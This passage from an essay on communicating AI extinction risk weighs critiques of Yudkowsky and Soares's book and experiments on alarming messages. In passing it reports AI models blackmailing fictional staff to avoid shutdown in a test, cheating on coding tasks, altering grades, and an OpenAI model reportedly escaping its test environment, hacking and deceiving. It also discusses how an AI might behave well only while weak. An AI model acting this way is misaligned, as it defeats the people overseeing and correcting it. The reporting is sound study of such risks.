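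Alexander, whom Bensinger quotes, answered that Anthropic's leaders do not call the situation hopeless because "they genuinely believe something different from you". The essay partly supports him. Amodei denies that dangerous misalignment is inevitable "or even probable, from first principles", and calls it a real risk with a measurable probability. If he believes that, he is speaking plainly when he says it in a measured tone. Bensinger says he never asked Anthropic to call the situation hopeless, and that a company can believe it might succeed and still raise a much louder alarm.

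Bensinger quotes Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside Anthropic, who thought the essay strongly implied that the company "has this covered", meaning that it could build powerful AI at reasonable risk if it had a small lead over its rivals. Greenblatt disagreed, and guessed that many Anthropic employees working on alignment, safety and security did too. Hubinger's later warning that AI could kill everyone is consistent with that guess but doesn't confirm it, since Amodei's own estimates of the chance of disaster are about as high.

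Anthropic has also tried to make the danger vivid through experiments. In one, its AI model, Claude, learned that it was about to be shut down and sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible. Willison (2026) quotes a member of the company's alignment team as saying that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". Soares says such experiments have done as much to persuade officials as the growing power of AI.

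Greenblatt wished that Amodei would separate what a reasonable government should do, given what Amodei knows, from what he thinks governments should do while political will is limited. Amodei could do this and keep his measured tone. Greenblatt guessed that Amodei would favour very strong government action if the will existed. A commenter on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* had proposed much the same for everyone Leahy and Alfour accused, suggesting that they state their ideal policy alongside the one they are currently asking for.

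## Do confident predictions of doom damage credibility?

People who are nearly certain that AI will kill everyone will sound that way if they follow the advice to speak plainly. Others in the AI safety community think this damages trust in the whole field, because careful listeners may reject a claim that nobody can fully justify, and the public may stop listening if years pass without a disaster. The argument has centred on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

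### What the book claims and demands

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out the conditions Yudkowsky and Soares attach to their prediction. They hold that everyone on Earth will die if any company or group builds an artificial superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". They repeat this on the book's campaign page, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, and add, "We do not mean that as hyperbole."

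The claim is conditional, so it could still be true if humanity survived because nobody built such a system. It also doesn't cover weaker AI, and the authors have some hope for narrow systems that do biomedical research. They seem to use "current techniques" to mean training methods in which an automatic process adjusts a system's inner workings until it performs well, while its developers understand little of the result. *The title is reasonable*, a defence of the book on LessWrong, reads the phrase this way but admits that the book is slightly unclear about it.

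The authors also use "superintelligence" in a demanding sense. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which they published online with the book, defines it as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Such a system could kill everyone by definition, but people still dispute whether it would and whether developers could first learn how to prevent it.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to be completely certain. In an online answer to readers, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they compare their book's title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend raising a vial of poison. A brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend, but nobody would add that to the warning. They still think it "overwhelmingly more likely" that a superintelligence built in a rush would kill everyone.

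They want an international treaty to ban superintelligence. They advise against smaller first steps that would only keep open the option of stopping later, because they think the situation is already out of hand. Their draft would prohibit training runs above a set amount of computation and create an agency to enforce the limit. Countries would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into facilities that the agency monitors. Soares told The Spectator that if diplomacy failed, countries should be prepared to bomb a rogue state's data centres, even if that state had nuclear weapons.

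Justifying a demand this large requires a lot of confidence that the danger is severe. Someone who thinks the danger is real but modest might want safety tests and reporting rules, but would probably not risk a war over a data centre.

### Defeatism and the neglect of easier gains

William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, puts the existential risk from AI at roughly 1–10%. He favours an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach of pursuing many technical and political measures at once, including ways to slow the most dangerous phase of AI development. He considers many of these measures easy wins, and he worries that the book will draw people away from them towards a ban that he thinks is extremely unlikely. Some readers might also make bad trade-offs, such as concentrating AI development so much that a small group could seize power.

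MacAskill also fears defeatism. Readers who accept that only a decades-long international ban can save humanity, but can't imagine governments agreeing to one, may conclude that working on the problem is pointless. He says that gloomy messages about climate change already have this effect. He doesn't think the risk of defeatism would justify misleading the public about one's views, and he is unsure whether the book does more good than harm.

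Yudkowsky has sometimes sounded defeatist. On 1 April 2022, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). It was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but he wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard". The campaign for the book is more hopeful. Its organisers tell readers that countries have held back from building the largest possible nuclear warheads and some of the most dangerous bioweapons, and can do the same with AI.

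MacAskill's most concrete evidence is a conversation with someone who took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously and was rich enough to double all charitable spending on AI safety. When he urged this person to start giving, they were annoyed, because they thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, which they considered a dumb idea that would never happen. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's 2023 *TIME* article was a big reason for this reaction. This is one conversation and a guess about its cause, but it illustrates a different problem from defeatism. The potential donor dismissed a whole field because of its best-known demand, so researchers who had never made that demand lost the money.

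In a long reply to MacAskill's review of the book, Bensinger, of MIRI, argued that calling a proposal unlikely can make it so, because potential supporters hear that it has no chance and stay quiet. He doubted that campaigning for a halt takes much away from other safety work. He also thought MacAskill's picture of the future warranted far more alarm, since it depended on several doubtful assumptions and left at least a one-in-ten chance of ruin. If a family had to escape a war zone on a plane with those odds of crashing, he wrote, one would hope to hear them being loud about how dire things were.

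Bensinger had partly misread MacAskill, whom he took to be more or less asking governments to let companies race. MacAskill answered that he believed nothing of the kind, wanted the world to have the option of slowing AI down, and found the current situation crazy. Shlegeris, who had called Bensinger's description a "ridiculous straw man", concluded from the exchange that the book emphasises the one strong claim he and MacAskill reject, when much weaker claims would support most of the same decisions. Bensinger replied that reviewers who agree with the weaker claims should tell their readers so, especially when a review on X has had more than 100,000 views.

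Both complaints seem fair, but the dispute over easier gains depends on how large the risk is and how far small measures can reduce it. If the risk is 10% and a set of modest measures would halve it, abandoning them for an unattainable treaty would be a serious mistake. One commenter who replied to MacAskill thought such measures would not get the risk below 50%, in which case they can't be called wins.

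### Presenting doom as settled

Zach Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism and sits on a trust that helps govern Anthropic, thanked Yudkowsky and Soares for bringing AI safety to a wider public, but thought they were wrong to present doom as certain. He cited estimates from 2022 in which AI researchers and experienced forecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at between 0.4% and 3%. He added that most people would refuse to take even a 0.3% risk of losing everyone they love.

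Robinson thinks false certainty distorts decisions. If AI is sure to kill everyone, there is no reason to weigh its possible benefits, such as cures for disease. People who think only about extinction may also overlook other dangers, including mass surveillance and authoritarian seizures of power. He distinguishes confidence based on evidence from confidence conveyed by delivery, and thinks the book's language is much more certain than its evidence justifies.

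Several readers objected that the book does not call doom inevitable, and one counted about four places where it says the opposite. Others defended Robinson because the book does treat doom as close to inevitable once somebody builds a superintelligence by current methods. One critic also rejected Robinson's point about benefits, arguing that humanity could wait and get the same cure for scarcity later with much less risk.

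Robinson mentioned a study that found no correlation between people's accuracy on near-term questions and their long-term forecasts. He meant this as a warning against Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence, but it also weakens his own case somewhat, because it undermines any claim that skilled forecasters have shown the risk to be 3% or less.

### The defence of the title

*The title is reasonable* takes up three complaints: that Yudkowsky and Soares exaggerated, that they are so overconfident that they will damage everyone's credibility, and that extreme and simple views will crowd out better ones. They are not exaggerating, since they have written the same thing for years and plainly believe it. *The title is reasonable* gives more weight to the complaint about crowding out, but says that people are also strongly biased towards believing that everything will be fine.

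The writer responds to the charge of overconfidence by asking critics to look at what the book claims. Its thesis assumes that researchers understand AI about as well as they do today, so someone who expects them to understand it far better before they build a superintelligence does not disagree with the thesis. The writer imagines a book from the 1950s called *Nuclear War Would Kill Us All*. Its claim would probably have been wrong, since a nuclear war might well leave survivors. But if its authors had sincerely argued the point and admitted that the survivors might be left with a ruined civilisation, the writer thinks it would have been pedantic to attack the title.

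The same writer puts the chance that a superintelligence built under these conditions would kill everyone at only about 60%, and the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe at 80%. So a committed defender of the title thinks there is about a 40% chance that it is false. The writer said "maybe" to a milder title, such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Loses*, which more of the community could have supported.

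According to the same post, Yudkowsky and Soares had already tried restraint. They kept a lower profile for about eight years after people told them they were bad at public relations, and they think the result was a race that OpenAI started. The post's writer also thinks that hardly anyone can shift the Overton window, and that those who manage it need conviction and will irritate some people. Scott Alexander describes a similar argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. When he was advising on grants, he asked MIRI why anyone should fund it instead of better-connected groups, and its answer was "moral clarity". Alexander describes most people in AI safety, himself included, as uncertain and confused.

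Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher, replied under the LessWrong post that the authors had acted reasonably given their beliefs and that the book was probably good on balance. But he understood them to be defending a probability of doom above 98%, and he expected many readers to "bounce off" a message so hard to justify. He thought a probability above 20% would be "highly defensible" and enough to support many of the same conclusions. His objection is partly tactical, because a critic can rebut the 98% claim by showing only a small chance of survival, and a reader who sees that done may dismiss the 20% claim too.

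Defenders can answer that Nanda is judging how confident the prediction sounds instead of testing the arguments for it. He thinks the subject is too complicated and the evidence too thin for anyone to justify such a number, and he replied that this was his main objection, rather than a flaw in any single argument.

Another commenter said the authors were using a "motte and bailey", defending a modest claim when challenged and advancing a bolder one otherwise. The modest claim is that everyone would die if a company built a superintelligence directly with today's methods. The bolder claim is that everyone will die on the present course without a miracle or a very long pause. The difference matters because companies expect AI systems to do much of the research that leads to superintelligence. Before anyone builds one, a million AIs might each have spent the equivalent of a century on making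 it safe, and it is unclear whether the resulting understanding would still be "anything like" the present one. The defender conceded that this was a reasonable disagreement and offered to edit the post.

### Is the case as strong as the claim?

The Argument's review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* argues that the only question that matters for a book titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is whether its central claim is true. Several reviewers who fear AI themselves thought the book did not show that the claim is true.

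Clara Collier's main criticism in *More Was Possible* is that Yudkowsky and Soares insist humanity gets only one try at making AI safe, yet she found almost no argument in their book that AI's abilities will jump suddenly. MIRI's older writings describe such a jump as an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI improves itself so fast that it passes from below human ability to far above it almost at once. People would then have a single chance to make it safe, whereas gradual improvement would let them learn from the failures of weaker systems.

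Yudkowsky had told her that his case does not depend on a sudden jump, and Bensinger's reply to MacAskill explains why. Bensinger imagines a ruler who says that his general can never stage a coup because the general receives only one new soldier a day. The army still eventually grows large enough, and tests of the general's loyalty while he was weak may not show what he will do when he is strong. Similarly, an AI that behaves well while people can switch it off might behave differently once they can't.

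This is a good reason to distrust safety tests, but it doesn't show that they must fail. Collier made this point in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal of her review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She wrote that the book argues that current techniques will necessarily fail, but gives reasons only to think that they might. A ruler who had watched the general closely for years, and perhaps replaced a few disloyal predecessors, would know something useful about him.

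Shlegeris found the same gap. He was sympathetic to the claim with its conditions attached, but thought the authors moved too easily between that version and the unconditional one in the title. The unconditional claim also requires that nothing that changes before superintelligence arrives will affect the outcome. Shlegeris expects those years to offer many chances to reduce the risk, because researchers will have powerful AIs to study and more experience of AIs doing harmful things. He complained that the authors say almost nothing in the book about why they think these changes won't be enough.

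Even so, Shlegeris would recommend the book to a general reader. He knew of nothing half as good at explaining the basic danger, and he liked the prose, which the reviewer in Transformer's *Book Review* called "unbearably smug and self-satisfied". Collier would send newcomers to Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead, which she finds more coherent. She also objects to praising the book just for drawing attention to AI risk. The book's premise of one unstoppable AI leads to strict limits on chips, which mainstream safety groups think would wreck the world economy. Readers who accept the book's version of the danger will therefore probably want different laws from those who accept Collier's.

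### The charge that nobody can test it

Some of the harshest criticism came from outside the AI safety community. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) called the book's method closer to theology than to science. The three have a commercial interest in the answer because they founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs. They acknowledge in their first line that critics say their work will destroy the world, but their argument deserves a reply on its merits.

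Barnett and his colleagues ask that a theory of how training shapes an AI's goals make predictions that today's systems could prove false. They do not ask for evidence from an actual superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think training produces "alien" drives that only partly match what developers want. The evidence they give online includes an AI that blackmailed people in a test, one that cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot, Grok, that praised Hitler. Barnett and his colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are human behaviors, so the examples fit a theory of human-like drives at least as well.

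Barnett and his colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of dismissing good behaviour. The pair say that a chatbot's friendliness is little evidence of its real motives, because its makers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett's group compares this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone, which nobody should believe without some specific sign of a plot. They add that developers have made each generation of chatbots easier to control by releasing it, finding problems and fixing them.

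A forum writer who signs as S.K. answered the essay line by line in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*. S.K. pointed out that no AI at the time could survive on its own or take over, so a hostile one would have had nothing to gain by trying. The absence of attempts is therefore weak evidence of goodwill. S.K. also doubted that human-like drives would be reassuring, given what people have done to one another, and described some behaviour that does look alien, such as one chatbot's obsession with spirals.

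Other defenders questioned the demand for testable predictions. One commenter argued that a logical case for a future danger can be sound before anyone has observed the danger. Another writer compared the dispute to two people watching a dog in a burning room. If one says the fire will kill the dog and the other expects the fire to go out, they can test their disagreement by watching the fire. If both expect the fire to grow but one thinks the dog will somehow survive, they have no test until the end, and the optimist's forecast is as unfalsifiable as the pessimist's.

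That fairly answers the charge of theology, but it doesn't explain why anyone should be 98% sure. If the evidence can't distinguish between two theories, a listener has no reason to be nearly certain of one. Barnett and his colleagues face the same problem when they infer that much stronger systems will be safe because controllable ones behave well.

### Crying wolf

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, described how an early warning could backfire. He put the chance of misaligned AI running the world at between 10% and 90% if companies developed it soon on roughly the existing course, and he wrote that if everything were up to him, the world would pause. But he worried about a partial pause, such as one that limited large training runs while companies kept improving chips and algorithms. If people later decided that the advocates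 had "cried wolf" and lifted the pause, companies could use all the improvements they had accumulated, and AI might advance faster than if there had been no pause.

Bostrom later listed a similar danger among the ways a pause could go wrong. If a pause came too early, people might conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause when they needed to. A supporter of a pause replied that, with hindsight, this might have been true of one in 2023 but was unlikely to be true in 2026. The supporter conceded a good deal, since campaigners did call for a pause in 2023.

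Both versions of the worry are about a policy that wastes an opportunity. A prediction can also become less convincing even if no policy follows, when people remember being told that disaster was close and notice that they are still alive.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it is too dangerous to wait for proof. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they recall the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first test was six years away. They think there is a strong chance that nobody will know when superintelligence is coming until it is too late for governments to act. People can make rules for an ordinary danger after the first accident, but they could not do so after an extinction.

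The size and permanence of the potential loss are a strong argument for acting early. That argument works just as well for somebody who thinks the risk is 20%, so it gives an advocate no reason to sound surer than the evidence allows.

### How one failed warning changes trust: an illustration

A forecaster puts more trust at stake with a bold warning than with a cautious one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a listener hears a forecaster confidently predict a disaster by a certain date and thinks the forecaster is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. The disaster follows 80% of confident warnings from reliable forecasters and 20% of those from unreliable ones.

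In a hypothetical group of 100 forecasters, 50 are reliable and give confident warnings that prove right 80% of the time. The other 50 are unreliable, and their warnings prove right 20% of the time. If each forecaster gives one warning, 10 reliable and 40 unreliable forecasters will be wrong. Only 10 of those 50 are reliable, so after one failed warning, a listener should lower their estimate of the chance that a forecaster is reliable from 50% to 20%.

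Now suppose the reliable forecasters had said 30%, and disaster follows 30% of their warnings, while it still follows 20% of the unreliable forecasters' warnings. With 50 forecasters in each group, 35 reliable and 40 unreliable ones see no disaster. When no disaster comes, the listener's confidence that a forecaster is reliable therefore falls only slightly, from 50% to about 47% (35 out of 75).

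| Reliable forecaster's estimate | Trust before | Trust if no disaster follows | Trust if the disaster happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 30% | 50% | about 47% | 60% |

A second miss would reduce trust to about 6% for the confident forecaster and 43% for the cautious one. But the confident forecaster also gains more trust from being right. Caution makes it harder to tell good forecasters from bad ones. If the only aim is to earn trust over many forecasts, someone whose 80% forecasts come true about 80% of the time should therefore be willing to say 80%.

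Predictions of extinction don't fit this model. The book sets no date, so no particular year can prove it wrong, though impatient listeners may count every uneventful year against it. Its claim also depends on somebody building a superintelligence, so if governments heed the warning and ban superintelligence, they will never learn whether the authors were right. If the authors are right and governments ignore them, nobody will survive to trust them more. The last column of the table is therefore empty for a forecast of extinction, because the forecaster can lose trust over the main prediction but can't gain any.

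Soares has come closer to naming a date in conversation. He told The Spectator that his best guess is that a child born now is more likely to be killed by AI than to finish high school. Most children born in 2025 would finish high school around 2043, so people could eventually judge him by this guess. Until then, they have to judge advocates by their predictions about smaller and earlier events.

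### How earlier predictions turned out

Yudkowsky has clearly been wrong about AI before. He predicted that it would take almost no time to get from the intelligence of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but Collier notes that it has spent years in between. He also long doubted neural networks, the technology behind every leading system today, and has admitted that this was a mistake. Barnett and his colleagues add that neither Yudkowsky nor Soares foresaw how easily companies would get capable language models to act friendly.

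Collier is more troubled that Yudkowsky's conclusion hasn't changed since 2006. He assumed then that programmers would design an AI's mind by hand, and he concluded that it would end up with alien values. The book explains that companies now grow AI systems through training that they barely understand, but reaches the same conclusion. Yudkowsky and his co-author can reply that the danger comes from superintelligence itself, however people build it. But Collier says it is then odd to offer the details of current training as evidence.

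People who expected slow AI progress have often made worse forecasts than those who expected fast progress. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July 2025. In 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049. They moved that date to 2037 in 2022 and to 2033 in 2023. Christiano, who thinks AI will probably improve gradually, lost a bet with Yudkowsky about its progress in mathematics. He had said in 2022 that losing might lead him to raise his probability of a sudden takeoff to 50%. Yudkowsky thought fast progress was more likely than Christiano did, but winning the bet doesn't show that he expected it.

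These results show that Yudkowsky has been right about some surprises in what AI can do and wrong about how AI developed. They provide little evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill people. The study Robinson cited suggests more generally that a good record on near-term questions may not be much of a guide to the accuracy of predictions about the distant future.

Predictions about how AI systems come to behave are more relevant. *Book Review*, published in Changing Lanes, complained that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. When the reviewer republished it, he disclosed an Anthropic experiment that might count against his objection. Researchers asked AI models to grade transcripts and told them that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author. The models gave good grades about 74% of the time. When they were told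 instead that a good grade would lead to punishment, they gave good grades 3% of the time. The models seem to have changed their judgments to spare someone harm, which supports the premise that AIs can develop wants of their own. It doesn't support the further premise that those wants will be alien, since mercy is a familiar human motive.

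## What do experiments and polls show about alarming messages?

People disagree about whether predictions of doom repel listeners or make them take the danger seriously, and researchers can test both claims. Since 2023, academics, students and campaign groups have shown warnings about AI to thousands of people and recorded their reactions. Many of these testers want the public to worry about AI, and most measured opinions within minutes of the warning. They also set out to learn different things. For example, a warning can raise somebody's estimate of the danger without getting them to act, and an article about extinction may persuade more people than no article but fewer than an article about jobs.

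### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares spent about 13 minutes at Harvard presenting the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then interviewed him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that AI systems trained on human writing will understand human values better than older designs would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys.

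The surveys asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% before the talk to 56.9% after it. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but respondents had only seven ranges to choose from, and those two values are one step apart.

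People who knew little about the subject moved most.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The table leaves out one other person, who had heard nothing. The four groups started with similar estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better placed to appreciate the counterarguments, but only two of the ten changed their estimates, and they call that evidence weak. The experts may instead have already heard Soares's case and taken it into account.

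People who attend a talk about a book with that title are not typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates who were asked about the same statement in a 2024 survey. This self-selection doesn't explain why estimates rose during the event, but it makes the rise a poor guide to how a sceptic or an uninterested voter would respond. About half of those present also did not complete both surveys, and anyone whom Soares annoyed may have left without answering the second.

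The study had no control group. Kestin and Soares could have randomly assigned volunteers to this event or a talk about something else, then compared the changes. Without such a comparison, nobody can separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of thinking about the subject for an hour or wanting to give the expected answer. Anonymous answers reduce that last problem but don't remove it.

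Soares was also evaluating his own performance, with his interviewer as co-author. They reported awkward results and listed most of these limitations themselves, but their stake in the outcome could have influenced many small choices about questions and emphasis. For example, telling respondents to assume that companies would continue unimpeded probably raised the estimates in both surveys. An independent team might have dropped that assumption or surveyed the audience again a month later. The event did not test the effect of tone, because Soares gave only one version of his talk.

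### Tests that compare messages

Some people change their answers after reading almost anything. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four quick polls of about 570 Americans in total. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or a substantial loss of human power, read one of eleven short arguments, and then estimated it again. One argument was a dummy, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer. The real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 points, roughly a fifth of the rise at Harvard.

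The dummy did poorly at raising estimates, as it should have, but people rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. A campaigner who asks a focus group whether a message is compelling may therefore learn little about whether it changes minds.

In an earlier and much smaller round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates and only seven raised them. The public usually sees warnings about AI alongside rebuttals, so tests that show only the warning probably overstate its effect. The result also gives some support to Nanda's worry that easily attacked claims will lose readers, although the poll did not compare bold claims with cautious ones.

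The argument from expert opinion did worst, which is surprising because advocates use it constantly, as ControlAI's advisers do with legislators. A commenter offered a good explanation. The argument mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at about 5%, but participants' own estimates had started at an average of 24% and a median of 11%, so many participants would have learned that experts were less worried than they were.

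Asking people whether a text has moved them gives far more impressive results. In a pilot for *Effective AI Outreach*, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% then said they were more concerned. The material differed from that of AI Impacts, but people who can guess which answer a campaigner wants may well give it.

*AI X-risk in the News*, a study by the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of the danger, used real news items instead. It asked people for ratings from 0 to 10 before and after they read an article or watched a video. The items differed in outlet, format and length as well as tone, so the study can compare whole items but cannot isolate the effect of alarming language. A commenter on *Paper summary*, a post about another study by the group's researcher Alexia Georgiadis, warned that members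 of the online survey panel Prolific are unusually liberal and educated.

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna isolated tone more carefully. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, she randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. One was a control group, and each of the others read a different article explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping control. One article focused only on the risks, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

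The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. It also produced the most support for a six-month pause in AI development. But readers found it less credible than the hopeful article, which partly offset its effect on their estimates.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. Johanna found that the hopeful article's readers were more likely to think regulation would work. Hopeful and frightening articles both made people somewhat more likely to say they would read or talk about the subject.

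Both sides of the argument over tone can use these findings. Campaigners for a pause have some reason to frighten people, while campaigners for a regulator can offer hope without losing support. Johanna urges caution about her results because she tested many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article for each emotion, so something else in the articles may have caused the differences.

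Critics of AI safety advocates often object when they describe AI systems as if they were people who think and decide. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, with or without such language. They found that the wording made little or no difference to readers' views, including their opinions of AI's impact on society and of safety testing.

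Another 97 people in the same experiment read a packet the researchers called "Doomsday", which contained excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues suggest that the content of a text may matter more than its style.

The Doomsday result is weaker than it looks because the researchers compared these readers only with their own earlier answers. They also asked different questions about safety testing before and after, so some of the change in those answers may come from the questions. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet changed readers' views about humans losing control of AI, the belief closest to the extinction argument. The packet may have made people dislike AI more without convincing them of the danger that worries the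 AI safety community most.

### Extinction compared with other harms

None of these tests recorded what people did, and none compared messages about catastrophe with messages about other topics. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, made that comparison in October 2025. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. They repeated this 15 times with different sets.

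Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. One unpopular message can noticeably worsen the result for a theme that has only three. This happened to mental health because of a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. The other two mental health messages drew about as many votes for best as for worst.

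This method makes people choose between messages, so it shows which they prefer but not how well any of them works. An extinction message could finish last and still persuade many people. The test also relied on people's predictions of their own behaviour. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own job as a political issue, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A theme that wins a preference test might therefore produce few letters to Congress.

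Trippenbach and colleagues suggest psychological reasons why messages about extinction performed poorly. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms operate with AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an apparent counterexample because it affected public opinion. The researchers argue that nuclear destruction was not abstract to viewers, who knew about Hiroshima and in many cases remembered the Second World War.

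Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, went further and tried to measure action. Its director had complained in *How to mobilize people on AI risk* (Nadel, 2025) that virtually no research existed on how to turn concern about AI into participation. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the group then ran a randomised trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults, who read about different harms from AI. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation.

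The petition makes this trial more informative than an opinion survey, but the forum post does not break down the signatures by topic, so it is unclear whether readers of the extinction text signed less often than the others or about as often. The index seems to set the best-performing topic at 100. If so, extinction's score of 14 shows a large gap between it and the environment, but not how many people the extinction text persuaded.

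Still, two teams using different methods in different countries both found that extinction ranked last. That is a good reason for a mass campaign not to open with extinction. The finding is less relevant to what an adviser should tell a senator in private, since neither team tested officials or experts.

A real incident may make extinction seem less remote. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes tests in July and August in which groups of conservative and liberal men and women used dials to register their reactions to scripts. The July script cited warnings from Musk, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a reason to fear catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

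Between the two rounds, the full extent of an incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively became public. It became known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with this story. Most participants had not heard it, and many were horrified. They stopped dismissing future dangers as implausible scaremongering and compared the incident to *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*.

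Engagious does not give the number of participants. It also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, for example by acknowledging in the second that the danger sounded like science fiction. The incident probably helped, but this was not a controlled comparison. The executives' warnings failed, which is consistent with the poor result for expert opinion in AI Impacts' poll, although participants in that poll read a different argument.

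In Engagious's first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but accepted specific rules. An advocate who wants such rules may not need to convince voters that AI could kill them. The results are less encouraging for Soares, who wants a halt to superintelligence, because accepting a testing rule does not mean accepting a ban.

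### Does fear make people act?

Psychologists have studied frightening messages for decades, mostly in public health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) pooled the results of many of their experiments and found that fear generally helps to change attitudes, intentions and behaviour. It helps more when the message also tells people what they can do to protect themselves, which is an important qualification for anyone who warns about AI.

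People can act on a health warning themselves, by quitting smoking or vaccinating a child, and be safer for it. Nobody can protect their own family from superintelligence in this way. They can write to a legislator or join a march, but the result depends on governments and thousands of other people. The finding about fear alone may therefore apply to AI better than the finding about protective action. Johanna's experiment suggests that people care whether a remedy would work, since belief that regulation would be effective helped to explain their support for it. MacAskill's fear that people will give up if the only remedy seems impossible rests on similar reasoning.

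Climate change is a closer comparison, because it too requires collective action against a danger that many people find distant. *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested short messages and exercises on people in 63 countries. A gloomy message about the consequences of warming made people more willing to share information on social media. But it did not make them put more effort into a tedious task that paid for real trees, so measuring only sharing would have made the message look like a clear success.

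That result should worry campaigners who judge an AI video by how widely it spreads, though it may not transfer completely to AI. Most people had heard about climate change many times and made up their minds long before the study, whereas many still know little about superintelligence. A warning could teach them something new, and sharing it would help a movement that is short of public attention. Planting trees through a dull task on a screen also differs from political action, and somebody who won't do it might still sign a petition or change their vote.

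In another climate study, *Tell don’t ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with the British branch of the protest group Extinction Rebellion to test messages on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three cities. When asked what would motivate them, people chose gentle and polite messages. On Facebook, however, urgent messages that told people what to do, together with pictures of the damage, got more engagement. "Asking nicely backfires," Shreedhar said in LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*.

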